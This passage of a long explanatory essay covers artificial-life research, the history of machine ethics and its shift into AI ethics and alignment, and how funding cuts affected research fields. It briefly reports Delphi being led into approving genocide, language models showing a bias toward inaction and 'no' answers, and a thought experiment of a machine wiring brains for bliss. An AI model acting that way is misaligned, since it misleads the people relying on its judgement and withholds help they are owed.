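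The Avida paper, published three years later, is the best answer to Maynard Smith because it tested a claim from evolutionary theory with controls and repeated runs. The facts it established are about programs, though, and biologists have to judge separately how well they apply to organisms.

### Fourteen problems

The 2000 conference also led to the list by Bedau and colleagues, who modelled it on the mathematician David Hilbert's famous list of 1900. It has three groups:

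- **How life arises:** make a simple organism from chemicals, get life to arise in a simulated chemistry, find out whether radically different forms of life are possible, simulate a single cell's whole life, and explain how rules and symbols come from physics.
- **What evolution can do:** find out what is inevitable in open-ended evolution, how organisms acquire general-purpose responses, how levels of organisation form, how predictably organisms and ecosystems evolve after humans alter them, and how evolution handles information.
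- **Mind, machines and culture:** get intelligence to emerge in an artificial living system, assess the role of machines in life's next major transition, model how culture and biology evolve together, and set ethical principles.

Bedau and colleagues thought significant progress on the first ten problems on their list was possible within a decade. The clearest progress on cell simulation came from outside the field. In 2012 a Stanford team published a computer model of the life cycle of the bacterium *Mycoplasma genitalium*. The list had asked for a simulation built up entirely from molecules, but the team combined separate models of the cell's processes. In Avida, fewer than half of 50 identical starts led to EQU, by paths of 51 to 721 steps, which bears on what is inevitable in evolution. There has been no comparable advance on open-ended evolution, which was also the most common answer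 (48 responses) when the survey asked what the field should work on next.

### Random code and foundation models

Work on getting life to arise in a simulation advanced again in 2024. Ray had written his first self-copying program by hand, but *Computational Life*, by researchers at Google and the University of Chicago, started with random programs that could not copy themselves. In one version, the simulation repeatedly picks two short programs, joins them end to end, runs the result so that they can overwrite each other, and separates them again. No rule rewards copying, but self-copying programs tended to appear, with or without random mutation, and more complicated behaviour followed.

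The 2000 list had already set a higher standard for such a result. Self-copying programs that arose from random instructions would count only if their internal organisation and boundaries also came from lower-level activity. The joined-program version falls short because the simulation sets where each program begins and ends.

*Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) separates replicators that someone designed, like Ray's, from those that arise unaided, and notes that John Koza had already found self-copying programs by random search in another language. *Life at the Boundary of Chemical Kinetics and Program Execution* (2025) draws on the 2024 work to connect programs with the rates of chemical reactions. *BFF* (2026), named after the programming language used in the joined-program version, offers simple explanations for the phenomena. Its acknowledgements credit Vassilis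 Papadopoulos with raising the point that self-copying programs arise quickly by chance. If they often do, their appearance is less surprising, and the harder question is what happens next.

*Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) addressed another weakness of the field, its reliance on people adjusting simulations by hand until something interesting happens. The method used a foundation model, a large neural network trained on broad data, that could relate images to text. The model scored videos of simulations, and a search program used the scores to look for simulations that matched a target, kept producing novelty over time, or differed as much as possible from one another. The search found new lifelike patterns in two well-known simulations. It also found cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple rules)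 that were open-ended like Conway's Game of Life, the most famous cellular automaton.

This may give researchers the shared measure they lacked, since any group can run the same model on its own simulations. But the model learned from pictures and descriptions that people made, so the score measures what looks new to such a model. Cowan's complaint about resemblance also applies, because a simulation can look alive without working like a living thing.

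### A journal and a society, but few posts

Langton, who founded artificial life, left the Santa Fe Institute in the late 1990s and has published no research since. The field's conferences continued without him, and members set up the International Society for Artificial Life soon after the 2000 meeting. Rasmussen and colleagues guessed that up to a thousand people in the field had not attended that meeting. MIT Press's quarterly journal for the field had an impact factor of 0.667 in 2020, or about two citations that year for every three papers from the previous two years, which is low for a scientific journal.

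The headcount figures cover a single year, so they can't show whether the field grew or shrank. The available evidence fits a small field that is still active but has stalled on its central problem.

Artificial life has only a partial institutional home. The nine people who wrote the 2000 list worked in places such as a zoology department, a national laboratory and a private company, and none gave a department of artificial life as their address. A student who specialised in the subject would have had to find a job in another one. Rasmussen and colleagues also said money was hard to get because the work was only loosely connected to traditional fields. They pointed to narrower offshoots that funders could recognise more easily, such as genetic programming, in which programs evolve to solve a given task.

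A journal and a society seem to be enough to keep researchers in touch for decades, but they did not produce an agreed measure of open-endedness or a supply of permanent jobs. Some of the most striking recent work came from a company that needed neither the society nor its journal.

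## Machine ethics and its passage into AI ethics and alignment

Machine ethics is research on building machines that make moral judgements themselves. A typical question is whether a care robot should call a doctor when its owner has told it not to. Most people who now work near the field's central question call their subject AI ethics or AI alignment.

The evidence for this shift comes from literature surveys and from tracing terms, authors and citations, but some published attributions are wrong. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) credits a 2009 book by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen with coining "artificial moral agent", but Allen had already used the phrase in the title of a 2000 paper. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) credits the term "Friendly AI" to the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy,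 though the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was using it by 2001. These mistakes matter little for the ideas, but they suggest that machine ethicists did not know the literature on AI risk very well.

### How the field formed

*Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents* (van Wynsberghe and Robbins, 2018) traces the phrase "machine ethics" to a 1987 magazine article by Mitchell Waldrop. "Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent" (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, gave the subject its early shape. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said he had asked Varner, an ethicist, to join him because he himself was a philosopher of science and mind. Allen began with the technical question of whether a computer could work out the answers that Kant's or Bentham's ethics would give.

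Bentham's and Kant's theories are both hard to implement in a machine. Under Bentham's, the machine should choose the action that produces the most happiness, but an action's effects spread to more and more people over time, so the calculation has no natural stopping point. Under Kant's, it should act only on a rule that one could want everyone to follow, so it would first have to work out which rule an action expresses. Allen and his co-authors also considered a moral version of Turing's test, in which a judge discusses morality with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They noticed that a machine could fail this test by behaving better than people do.

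In 2005 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held a symposium on machine ethics. It brought most of the field's early researchers together and led to a collected volume in 2011, which the computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson edited. The philosopher James Moor then gave the field its most widely used distinction, which he restated for a general audience in Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*:

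- An **ethical-impact agent** is any machine whose operation has moral consequences, such as a kettle that can scald someone.
- An **implicit ethical agent** behaves acceptably because its designers made it safe and reliable. A cash machine pays out the right amount without any representation of honesty.
- An **explicit ethical agent** represents moral rules or considerations and calculates with them, much as a chess program represents the board and the legal moves.
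- A **full ethical agent** also has consciousness, free will and intentions. Humans are the only accepted examples.

Machine ethicists mostly tried to build explicit agents. Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2009) described three approaches. In the top-down approach, designers write a moral theory into the program. In the bottom-up approach, they train the program on examples of good and bad conduct. The hybrid approach, which Wallach and Allen thought was the most promising, combines the two.

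### MedEthEx

The Andersons and Chris Armen built one of the first hybrid systems, MedEthEx, in the mid-2000s. It dealt with a single type of medical dilemma, in which a competent adult patient refuses a treatment that would help and the health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind.

The system considered three duties from a standard approach to medical ethics: respecting the patient's autonomy, avoiding harm and doing good. Each of the two possible actions received a score on each duty, from −2 for a serious violation to +2 for the fullest satisfaction. Suppose a patient refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly save his life, because of an irrational fear of medicines. His decision isn't fully autonomous, so someone might score the case like this:

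| Action | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 |
| Accept the refusal | +1 | −2 | −2 |
| Difference | −2 | +4 | +4 |

The Andersons wanted the system to learn how the duties trade off, because adding up the scores would assume that one point of autonomy is worth exactly one point of avoided harm. They gave it four cases and the answers they believed medical ethicists agreed on. A learning program then searched for conditions on the differences in scores that reproduced all four answers.

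The rule it found was that a health worker should challenge a refusal if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good. In the antibiotic case, accepting the refusal would mean both. If the patient had understood the risks and refused for settled reasons of his own, the worker should accept the refusal, even if the patient would die. The worker should also accept a partly autonomous refusal if it meant losing only a small benefit.

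The range of scores allowed only 18 different cases, and the rule gave the answers the Andersons expected for the 14 it had not seen. They believed nobody had stated the rule explicitly before, so MedEthEx gave a little support to the hope that building machines would teach people something about ethics. But people did the hardest parts. Ethicists supplied the answers, and whoever entered a case had to decide whether the patient's fear made his choice less than autonomous, which is usually what doctors and families argue about. MedEthEx never got beyond an early prototype, though the Andersons later extended the approach to reminding patients to take their medicine.

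### Robots that intervene

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014), in *Towards an Ethical Robot*, tried something more physical. Their robot carried out a simulation of what would happen to itself and to others after each action it could take. In their simplest example, a person is walking towards a hole and the robot has four options, with danger scores from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal):

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to person |
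|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the person is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot chooses an action that is safe for itself. Otherwise it chooses the action least dangerous for the person. Here it moves ahead and to the right, and the slow collision keeps the person out of the hole.

In the experiment, a second small wheeled robot stood in for the person, and the hole was a marked square. Every half second a laptop simulated about 30 possible moves, each ten seconds ahead. The robot rescued the stand-in every time. Winfield and his colleagues then added another stand-in, and both headed for the hole from equal distances. According to Winfield's blog post *Towards an Ethical Robot* (2014), the robot rescued one of the two in 16 of the 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14.

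The robot usually had time to save one stand-in. In the failures, it set off towards one, recalculated, turned towards the other and reached neither. The team had deliberately given it no rule for choosing, partly because they thought ethicists should write such a rule. Picking one at random and sticking to the choice might well have saved more, so the 14 failures are evidence about the harm done by constant recalculation more than about hard moral choices. Winfield does not claim that an ethicist would call the robot ethical.

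The roboticist Ronald Arkin made the field's most controversial proposal, an "ethical governor" for autonomous weapons. The governor would encode the laws of war and the rules of engagement as constraints and block any attack that violated them. Another component could tighten the constraints after a bad outcome but never loosen them. Arkin argued that such weapons, unlike some soldiers, would not rape or pillage. He tested the idea only in simulation. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of just two efforts to put moral principles into real robots, their own group's and the Andersons'.

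### What the 2020 survey counted

Tolmeijer and colleagues searched eight databases, which returned about 700 results, and followed up related work by the same researchers. They found 49 papers describing 48 machines. Even that number overstates the field's output, because a paper needed only to describe a system in enough detail for someone else to build it.

Over half of the papers had no evaluation or only an informal one, such as a few worked scenarios or a remark that the results looked reasonable. The rest were split about equally between tests against the judgements of experts, lay people or the law, and formal proofs that a system met its specification. Such a proof doesn't show that the specification is a good one. Few researchers published their code. Only about 10% of the papers relied purely on learning, and most of the others used logic and hand-written rules.

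Tolmeijer and colleagues' survey found no benchmarks, few data sets and no agreement on what a correct answer would be. It described separate clusters of researchers who confirmed one another's assumptions and rarely communicated with other clusters. The field therefore lacked a shared method, much as research on open-ended evolution did. Tolmeijer and colleagues think moral disagreement explains little of this, since people mostly agree about ordinary situations. In 2006, researchers could have assembled a set of medical cases with answers that most doctors accept, and it would have cost less than building another robot.

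The survey is less useful for tracing where the work went. Its search terms were the field's own names for itself, and it excluded "Friendly AI" as purely theoretical. It would not count the later work of a researcher who moved to a neighbouring field and changed vocabulary. However, one of its 49 papers is by Stuart Armstrong, who worked on AI risk at Oxford, so machine ethics and AI risk research already overlapped somewhat in 2015.

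### The case against moral machines

By 2018 the field also had critics who thought it should not succeed. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins examined seven reasons (six by their own count) that machine ethicists had given for their work, and rejected them all.

Machine ethicists often said that robots in hospitals, homes and wars would inevitably need moral reasoning. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that a robot can be in a morally serious situation without having a moral role. Corti, a program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, gives its findings to a human operator, who decides what to do. People don't expect therapy dogs to reason about ethics either. Engineers make dangerous machines safe with guards, sensors and restrictions on where people may use them. Calling a safe robot "moral" doesn't make it safer, and it encourages users to believe the robot cares about them.

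Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also find two of machine ethicists' usual reasons for giving robots moral reasoning inconsistent. One is that robots will be too complex for designers to predict, and the other is that moral reasoning will lead the public to trust them. It is odd to ask the public to trust a machine whose behaviour its designers cannot predict. They wanted a moratorium on selling robots with supposed ethical reasoning, while academic research continued.

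Poulsen and colleagues, a group of eight that included the Andersons and Winfield, answered them one by one and often disagreed with each other. The Andersons said they had never claimed that machines must make every moral decision. They wanted humans to keep control where the ethics is in dispute, but thought that machines acting on their own already needed some moral guidance. Ben Byford pointed to driverless cars, which must react faster than a passenger can take over. Winfield wanted to know whether a computer can model moral behaviour, a reason that doesn't depend on such machines being useful, and he doubted that using them in the real world would be wise.

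In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan respond to the objection that people will never agree on a moral theory to program. They argue that a machine with a narrow job doesn't need universal agreement. The laws of war and the principles of medical ethics already have broad support, and everyone agrees that killing people for fun is wrong.

The critics are right about most of the systems that existed. Winfield's robot is a collision-avoidance system that gives priority to someone else's safety, and "safe" describes it well. But one of their own examples shows that a machine can enforce a moral judgement without doing any moral reasoning. They imagine a woman who has been drinking and needs to escape a violent partner, but whose car won't start because a built-in breathalyser has detected the alcohol. They use the case to show how hard it is to specify misuse to a machine. The car also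 enforces a judgement that its designers made in advance, and it cannot adjust to her situation. An emergency override might solve the problem more simply than an artificial moral agent, but someone would still have to decide when it should work.

### The route into AI ethics

Most AI ethics research now concerns the conduct of people. Poulsen and colleagues describe the study of how developers should behave as by far the larger branch of the subject, and machine ethics as the smaller one. British researchers, including Winfield, stated this shift in focus plainly in principles for robotics drafted in 2010, which say that humans, not robots, are responsible agents.

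AI ethics, the larger branch, had repeatable tests, which machine ethics lacked. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three companies' programs for guessing a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Anyone with the photographs could repeat the test, a company could fix its product and be tested again, and a regulator could turn the test into a legal requirement. Fairness has its own philosophical disputes, because researchers can define it in ways that conflict mathematically, but each definition can be measured. The EU's AI Act of 2024 took a similar approach, placing its duties on the organisations that build and use AI systems.

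Lawyers, social scientists and machine-learning researchers built most of AI ethics from ideas in their own disciplines, so saying that it absorbed machine ethics would be an overstatement. A few machine ethicists, such as Winfield, worked in both fields, and the word "ethics" carried over, but the idea of a machine that makes moral judgments did not.

### The route into alignment

The other route began outside universities. Yudkowsky used "Friendly AI" for a future superintelligence whose goals would be good for humanity. Machine ethicists were mostly unimpressed. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) doubted that machines would suddenly exceed human intelligence and complained that believers in this event assumed a great deal, including that intelligence is a kind of computation.

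The two groups still shared a vocabulary for a while. In "Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics" (2012), Muehlhauser (whose case studies of field growth appear earlier) and Louie Helm argued that every familiar moral theory would have terrible results if a powerful enough machine followed it to the letter. A machine told to maximise pleasure, for instance, might wire everyone's brain for constant bliss. The top-down approach would be dangerous as well as difficult for such a machine, so they suggested that designers look to what people actually value.

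The computer scientist Stuart Russell made "value alignment" a respectable academic phrase from about 2014. In the version he developed with colleagues in 2016, a robot aims to satisfy a human's preferences but starts out uncertain what they are and has to learn them from what the human does. Machine ethics and alignment research briefly shared a funder. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins named Elon Musk as a funder of artificial moral agents, and grants from his 2015 gift to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, went to Russell's work on value alignment and to Wallach.

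Preference learning then became practical. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. Their program gave each clip a score, r, and adjusted the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If two clips have equal scores, people should choose each one half the time. If one clip's score is higher by 1, people should choose it about 73% of the time. A second program learned to act in ways that earned high scores. After about 900 comparisons, the simulated robot could do a backflip, which is hard to specify by hand. OpenAI later used the same technique to train language models to follow instructions.

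Preference learning resembles MedEthEx in that both learn from human verdicts on pairs of options. The Andersons' program had to express its rule in terms of named duties, so a doctor could read the rule and object to it. Preference learning reduces those verdicts to one score, with no record of whether people liked an answer because it was kind, accurate or flattering, but it works on almost any task.

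Researchers in AI ethics generally didn't want machines to make moral judgments, and preference learning can treat a moral verdict and a taste in jokes as the same kind of data. As a result, few researchers in either area worked on the original problems of machine ethics, such as what a machine should do when its user's wishes conflict with a stranger's safety, how it should answer when reasonable people disagree, and whether it could ever act on moral considerations, as Moor hoped, instead of merely behaving as if it did. Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind, was an exception. He argued in 2020 that aligning AI with instructions, with preferences and with moral values are different aims, and that designers should look for principles that people with different moral outlooks could all accept.

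### Delphi and its critics

Language models brought the question back, because people could now type a moral problem in ordinary words and get an answer. In October 2021 Liwei Jiang, Yejin Choi and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a language model trained on 1.7 million examples of people's everyday moral judgements. Their paper had "machine ethics" in its title. Delphi could follow some changes of context, judging it wrong to kill a bear, acceptable to kill a bear to save your child, and wrong to explode a nuclear bomb to save your child. Human reviewers agreed with up to 92.1% of its answers, compared with 52.3% for GPT-3 without special training.

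The team also put Delphi online, and visitors soon got it to approve of genocide if it made everybody happy, and to rate being a white man as more morally acceptable than being a black woman. People were looking for these failures, so they don't measure the error rate in normal use, but they do show that a system with a high average score can still make errors no decent person would make.

Zeerak Talat and colleagues replied with an objection that better accuracy wouldn't answer. Delphi's data recorded the opinions of particular people, mostly American crowdworkers, about short descriptions. When the system labels an action "wrong", it presents those opinions as a verdict, hides disagreement and leaves nobody accountable for the judgment. Jiang and her colleagues accepted that the model reflected its sources' biases and said that they did not intend it to give advice. The objection is strong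 against a system that gives one-line verdicts but weaker against one that lays out the considerations and where people differ, as later chatbots can.

### Tests of moral competence, 2025 and 2026

Researchers now test general-purpose language models, which companies have already trained partly on human preferences, instead of building their own moral machines. *Human-Machine Agreement in Medical Ethics* (2025) evaluates such models on cases about patient autonomy, in the same field as MedEthEx.

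Danica Dillion and colleagues reported in 2025 that Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on moral dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice of the philosopher who writes *The New York Times*'s ethics column. This comparison is close to the test that Allen, Varner and Zinser discussed in 2000, and they would have recognised its weakness, which is that readers may be rewarding a fluent and considerate style.

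Vanessa Cheung and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the models they tested had a stronger preference for inaction than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse if the question was whether to refrain from an action rather than whether to take it. A person whose advice changed with the wording in this way would not seem to have weighed the case at all.

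In the same year, Yu Ying Chiu and colleagues addressed the long-standing lack of benchmarks with MoReBench, a set of 1,000 moral scenarios. Experts wrote more than 23,000 criteria for what good reasoning about the scenarios should include or avoid, such as noticing an affected person or weighing a trade-off. Two groups can therefore compare their systems without first agreeing on every verdict. Skill in mathematics, coding and science did not predict how well a model did on MoReBench. The criteria still depend on who the experts were, but other researchers can read and dispute them, as a doctor could with the MedEthEx rule.

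In February 2026 Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind, including Gabriel, argued in *Nature* that most existing tests measure a model's moral performance, meaning whether its answers are acceptable. They argued that people who rely on a model also need to know about its moral competence, meaning whether it gives those answers because of the morally relevant considerations. A famous dilemma may appear many times in a model's training data, so the model may be repeating what people usually say about it. Haas and her colleagues proposed testing models on unfamiliar cases, and changing details that should or shouldn't affect the answer to see whether it changes accordingly.

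## What sudden funding cuts did to research fields

Machine ethics lost people to neighbouring subjects without any sudden loss of money, so we can't learn from its history how much money matters. Government funding cuts caused by events such as a war or an election are more useful as natural experiments, because they probably weren't a response to the quality of the research.

Histories of AI most often mention the cuts associated with the Mansfield Amendment in the United States and the Lighthill report in Britain. Neither case is a clean natural experiment. Economists have found better ones, mostly in American biomedicine, but these involve established laboratories, which have more resources to draw on than a young field does.

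### The Mansfield Amendment

Mike Mansfield, the US Senate majority leader, wanted civilian agencies to pay for more of the basic research that the military was supporting. His amendment became section 203 of the defence authorisation act of 19 November 1969 (*Public Law 91-121*). It barred the Department of Defense from spending the act's funds on any research project without a "direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function or operation".

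The Defense Department told the armed services and ARPA, its research agency, to check every project. Mansfield then asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, how they had done it. GAO's *Implementation of 1970 Defense Procurement Authorization Act*, published in June 1970, reported that the services had reviewed about 6,600 basic research projects and disqualified 434. Only 220 of those had money from the 1970 budget, totaling $8.8 million, or about 2% of the $379 million available for research.

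The Navy disqualified 219 projects, the Air Force 151 and the Army the remaining 64. The Navy gave up a 14-year study of tooth decay because most sailors don't serve long enough to benefit from it. The Air Force gave up 26 of its 27 nuclear physics projects and a study of the whistling swan, which might collide with aircraft. Many of the researchers had time to prepare, since the Navy let 157 of its 219 projects run to the end of their contracts.

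Nobody had defined "direct and apparent", so officials often overruled one another. Army headquarters reinstated 14 of 28 projects that its field offices had dropped. The Navy's first reviewers objected to five of 200 projects in general physics, but the final list had 47. In astronomy, an Air Force review team rejected 88 projects and a more senior official restored 73. Comparing the dropped projects with the restored ones could have shown the effect of losing funding, because the two groups were probably alike in quality. But GAO recorded only the decisions and did not follow the researchers afterwards.

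A project could also pass the test with a new description. The Air Force told its offices to rewrite every statement of relevance, and the Navy had a separate category for projects that failed as described but would pass if reworded. The 2% figure may therefore overstate how much work changed, but it also leaves out scientists who expected a refusal and never applied, so it may understate the effect. The Navy also decided in April 1970 to close its programmes in fundamental and particle physics.

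*Department of Defense R&D in the University* reports that at Stanford University the amendment made officials describe the military purpose of research more carefully without much changing the research itself. *Resurgent Militarism in Academia*, from Science for the People, a magazine that campaigned against military science, describes a larger effect, with military work either leaving the universities for a time or becoming more openly military. Neither article suggests that the amendment did lasting damage to a whole field.

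Congress softened the rule within eleven months. Section 204 of *Public Law 91-441* (1970) required only that research have "a potential relationship to a military function or operation", and left that judgement to the Secretary of Defense. In the next section, Congress said the National Science Foundation should provide a larger share of the government's support for basic research.

Many accounts, including an encyclopedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, describe a second Mansfield Amendment in 1973 that limited ARPA to projects with direct military applications. That year's defence authorisation act, the U.S. Congress's *Public Law 93-155* (1973), contains no such clause. It repeals several sections of the 1969 and 1970 acts but leaves the "potential relationship" test unchanged. A separate appropriations act could still have contained a limit, but a mistaken date is more likely because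 the supposed 1973 rule is so similar to the 1969 one. Mansfield's name was also on other defence amendments in these years. Voteview's *93rd Congress > Senate > Vote 819* lists one on troop numbers, which the Senate rejected by 46 votes to 44 in June 1974.

The National Science Foundation took over some of the dropped work. Its budget request for 1971 included extra money for good projects that the military and other agencies no longer supported, and in 1972 it took responsibility for a dozen university materials research laboratories that ARPA had set up. The foundation's reviewers were already familiar with physicists, mathematicians and materials scientists. But the director of the Biological Computer Laboratory found no civilian agency to replace the Air Force, according to letters that Müller published.

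### How much the law changed at ARPA

ARPA provided most of the American funding for AI. The 1970 review disqualified none of its projects, although many histories say that the amendment forced the agency to stop paying for open-ended research. GAO thought ARPA had been lenient, and questioned a project of nearly $9.6 million to develop computer tools for behavioural scientists.

ARPA's director told a House committee that he and his deputy had reviewed all their projects in late 1967 and early 1968, and had tried to turn them towards defence or drop them. He said the law mainly repeated their own criteria, but also made them put each project's military relevance in writing. He had an obvious reason to say that his agency was already doing what Congress wanted, but if his account was true, the change began two years before the law.

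The cuts that AI researchers remember came in the 1970s. ARPA stopped paying for Shakey, the mobile robot at the Stanford Research Institute, in 1972. It began a five-year programme on understanding speech in 1971 and didn't renew it in 1976. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy, the best of the resulting systems, understood about 95% of test sentences from a vocabulary of about 1,000 words. But the speaker had to use sentences that fitted a fixed grammar, and ARPA had hoped for something a pilot could talk to. Popular accounts say that ARPA angrily cancelled Carnegie Mellon's $3 million contract in 1974, but that seems inconsistent with a demonstration there two years later.

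Hans Moravec, then a student at Stanford, blamed the researchers. He told the writer Daniel Crevier that they had promised ARPA too much, delivered less, and then felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal. He said some officials wanted to teach them a lesson by cutting contracts of $2 million a year "to almost nothing". George Heilmeier, who became director in 1975, asked for practical results from every programme. These causes fit the dates much better than a law that Congress had relaxed in 1970, although the habit of writing down a military purpose probably made it easier for later directors to refuse funding.

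It isn't clear that these cuts made the field smaller. The historian Thomas Haigh argued in 2023 that there was no "AI winter" in the 1970s. He found that the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main American computing society, had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Membership is weak evidence of doing research, since it could mean only paying for a newsletter, and the largest laboratories may still have suffered. But a dying field would be unlikely to attract so many new members. Other universities and companies were hiring people who knew AI, so the size of the field no longer depended on ARPA alone.

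### The Lighthill report

In 1972 the Science Research Council, which paid for most British university science, asked the mathematician James Lighthill for a personal review of AI. Some accounts wrongly say that Parliament commissioned it. Lighthill, a distinguished expert on fluid dynamics, had never worked on AI. He finished the report in July 1972, and the council published it with replies in 1973.

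Lighthill sorted the subject into three categories:

- **A, advanced automation:** machines that do a particular job, such as reading printed characters or guiding a missile.
- **C, computer-based research on the central nervous system:** models of how brains see, remember and use language.
- **B, the bridge between them:** mainly the building of robots that imitate several human abilities at once.

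Lighthill thought that advanced automation and computer-based research on the central nervous system had achieved less than people had hoped but were respectable. He expected each to grow closer to its neighbours, such as control engineering and psychology. A third area, mainly robot building, was supposed to bridge the two and justify treating all three as a single science. Lighthill found that it had produced so little that he doubted such a science existed. Without that bridge, he predicted, AI would be split up and absorbed into older subjects.

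Lighthill's main technical argument was the combinatorial explosion. When a program searches through possible actions, the number of sequences it has to examine multiplies at every step. If each chess position offers 30 moves, looking four moves ahead means examining 810,000 sequences, and looking ten ahead means about 590 trillion. Methods that work in a small, artificial world therefore fail in a realistic one unless the program has knowledge that rules out most of the possibilities. He thought researchers usually had to supply that knowledge themselves, separately for every problem.

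In 1973, the BBC filmed a debate at the Royal Institution in London on the claim that the general-purpose robot is a mirage. Lighthill faced the psychologist Richard Gregory; Donald Michie, who led robot research at the University of Edinburgh; and John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop.

McCarthy expanded his case in a review of the report, where he described AI as the study of the mechanisms of intelligence, such as ways to represent facts or search for a solution, whether a person or a machine used them. On that view, AI had its own subject and didn't need to be a bridge between two others. He added that its researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning. Michie similarly objected that Lighthill had left out the core of the field, which he saw as a branch of computing concerned with how machines use knowledge. He saw robots as a way to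 test such work.

McCarthy's definition answers the charge that AI had no subject, but recognising the combinatorial explosion did not solve it. Lighthill was right that the programs of the time worked only on small problems. McCarthy conceded part of this, complaining that much work in AI had the "look ma, no hands" disease, in which someone gets a computer to do something new and publishes the fact without examining why it worked.

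### What Britain cut, and how the field came back

Edinburgh had the most to lose. Michie's group had built Freddy, a robot that could pick the parts of a toy car out of a heap and assemble them. The council stopped supporting that line of research, and in 1974 the university created a Department of Artificial Intelligence under Bernard Meltzer and moved Michie to a small unit of his own. Christopher Longuet-Higgins, another of the founders, left for the University of Sussex.

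The cuts were less drastic than they sound in common accounts, which say that the British government ended support for AI in all but two or three universities. Few universities had an AI group before the cuts, and the main ones (Edinburgh, Essex and Sussex) continued. In July 1974 researchers met at Sussex for the first summer conference of the British AI society. Researchers at Edinburgh turned to work that needed no expensive hardware. In 1977 David Warren and his colleagues finished a fast version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Robert Kowalski had helped to develop its theory at Edinburgh.

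In "What is science for?" (2020), the historian Jon Agar argues that the report was not the verdict of an independent outsider. He shows that the Science Research Council gave Lighthill a preliminary steer. He also traces Lighthill's hostility to category B to his career-long belief that the best research stays close to practical problems. Category A had a practical problem and C was tied to the study of the brain, but B seemed to him to lack a comparable connection.

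If Agar is right, the report was partly a result of doubts the council already had. Edinburgh's robot work might have lost funding even without the report, because it was expensive and its leaders were quarrelling. Comparing British AI before and after 1973 would then overstate the report's effect. There is also no good comparison group, because American AI went through its own cuts and nobody asked Lighthill to review another field at a similar stage.

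The recovery began abroad in 1982, when Japan started its Fifth Generation project to build computers for reasoning, based on logic programming, the approach behind Prolog. The British government was worried about falling behind, and a committee under John Alvey, an engineer at British Telecom, recommended a national programme. The Alvey programme started in 1983 with about £350 million over five years from government and industry. It also funded microchips and software engineering, among other areas, so AI received only a share, under the name "intelligent knowledge-based systems". Also in 1983, Michie founded the Turing Institute in Glasgow.

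Britain lost most of a decade of robotics research, and some people who left never returned. But Edinburgh still had staff, students and widely used software when funding resumed, so the programme could expand existing groups. Japanese planners had adopted ideas that Edinburgh researchers helped to develop, and the British government responded by funding more AI research.

### Studies with comparison groups

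Economists who study more recent cuts compare researchers who lost money with similar researchers who didn't. Suppose laboratories with a cut go from ten papers a year to seven, while comparable laboratories without one go from ten to nine. The first group would probably have lost one paper anyway, so the estimated effect of the cut is a loss of two papers a year. This method, called difference-in-differences, is reliable only if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

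#### Gaps in grants

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) often takes weeks or months to renew a grant, even after deciding to do so. In "Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps" (2024), Wei Yang Tham and colleagues studied how these delays affected people in laboratories that depended on a single standard NIH grant, by linking university payrolls to census and tax records. After a gap of more than 30 days, the probability that a staff member was no longer working in the United States rose by 3 percentage points, or 40%. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently and were 90% less likely to publish in a given year. Those who kept working in the United States earned 20% less than their peers. The effects were greatest for trainees.

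This is a large effect for an interruption after which the grant was still paid. An earlier paper by Tham (2023) found that delays reduced spending, but did much less harm when the laboratory's head had other grants than when they had only one.

Senior researchers seem to cope better. In a 2011 paper, Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared NIH applicants whose scores fell just above and just below the level needed for funding, so the grant was nearly the only difference between the two groups. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only about one extra publication over the next five years, an increase of 7%. One likely reason is that many of the unsuccessful applicants found money elsewhere. This result is compatible with the other studies, because a professor who loses a grant usually still has a salary and can apply again, while a postdoctoral researcher on that grant has to find another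 job.

Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) used a similar comparison for early-career scientists. Narrowly missing a grant raised the chance of disappearing from the NIH system by more than 10%, but the near-misses who stayed later wrote more highly cited papers than the narrow winners. This may be partly because the least successful near-misses left, though the researchers concluded that their leaving didn't explain the whole difference. Looking only at those who stayed would make rejection seem good for the field.

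#### Cuts to a whole subject

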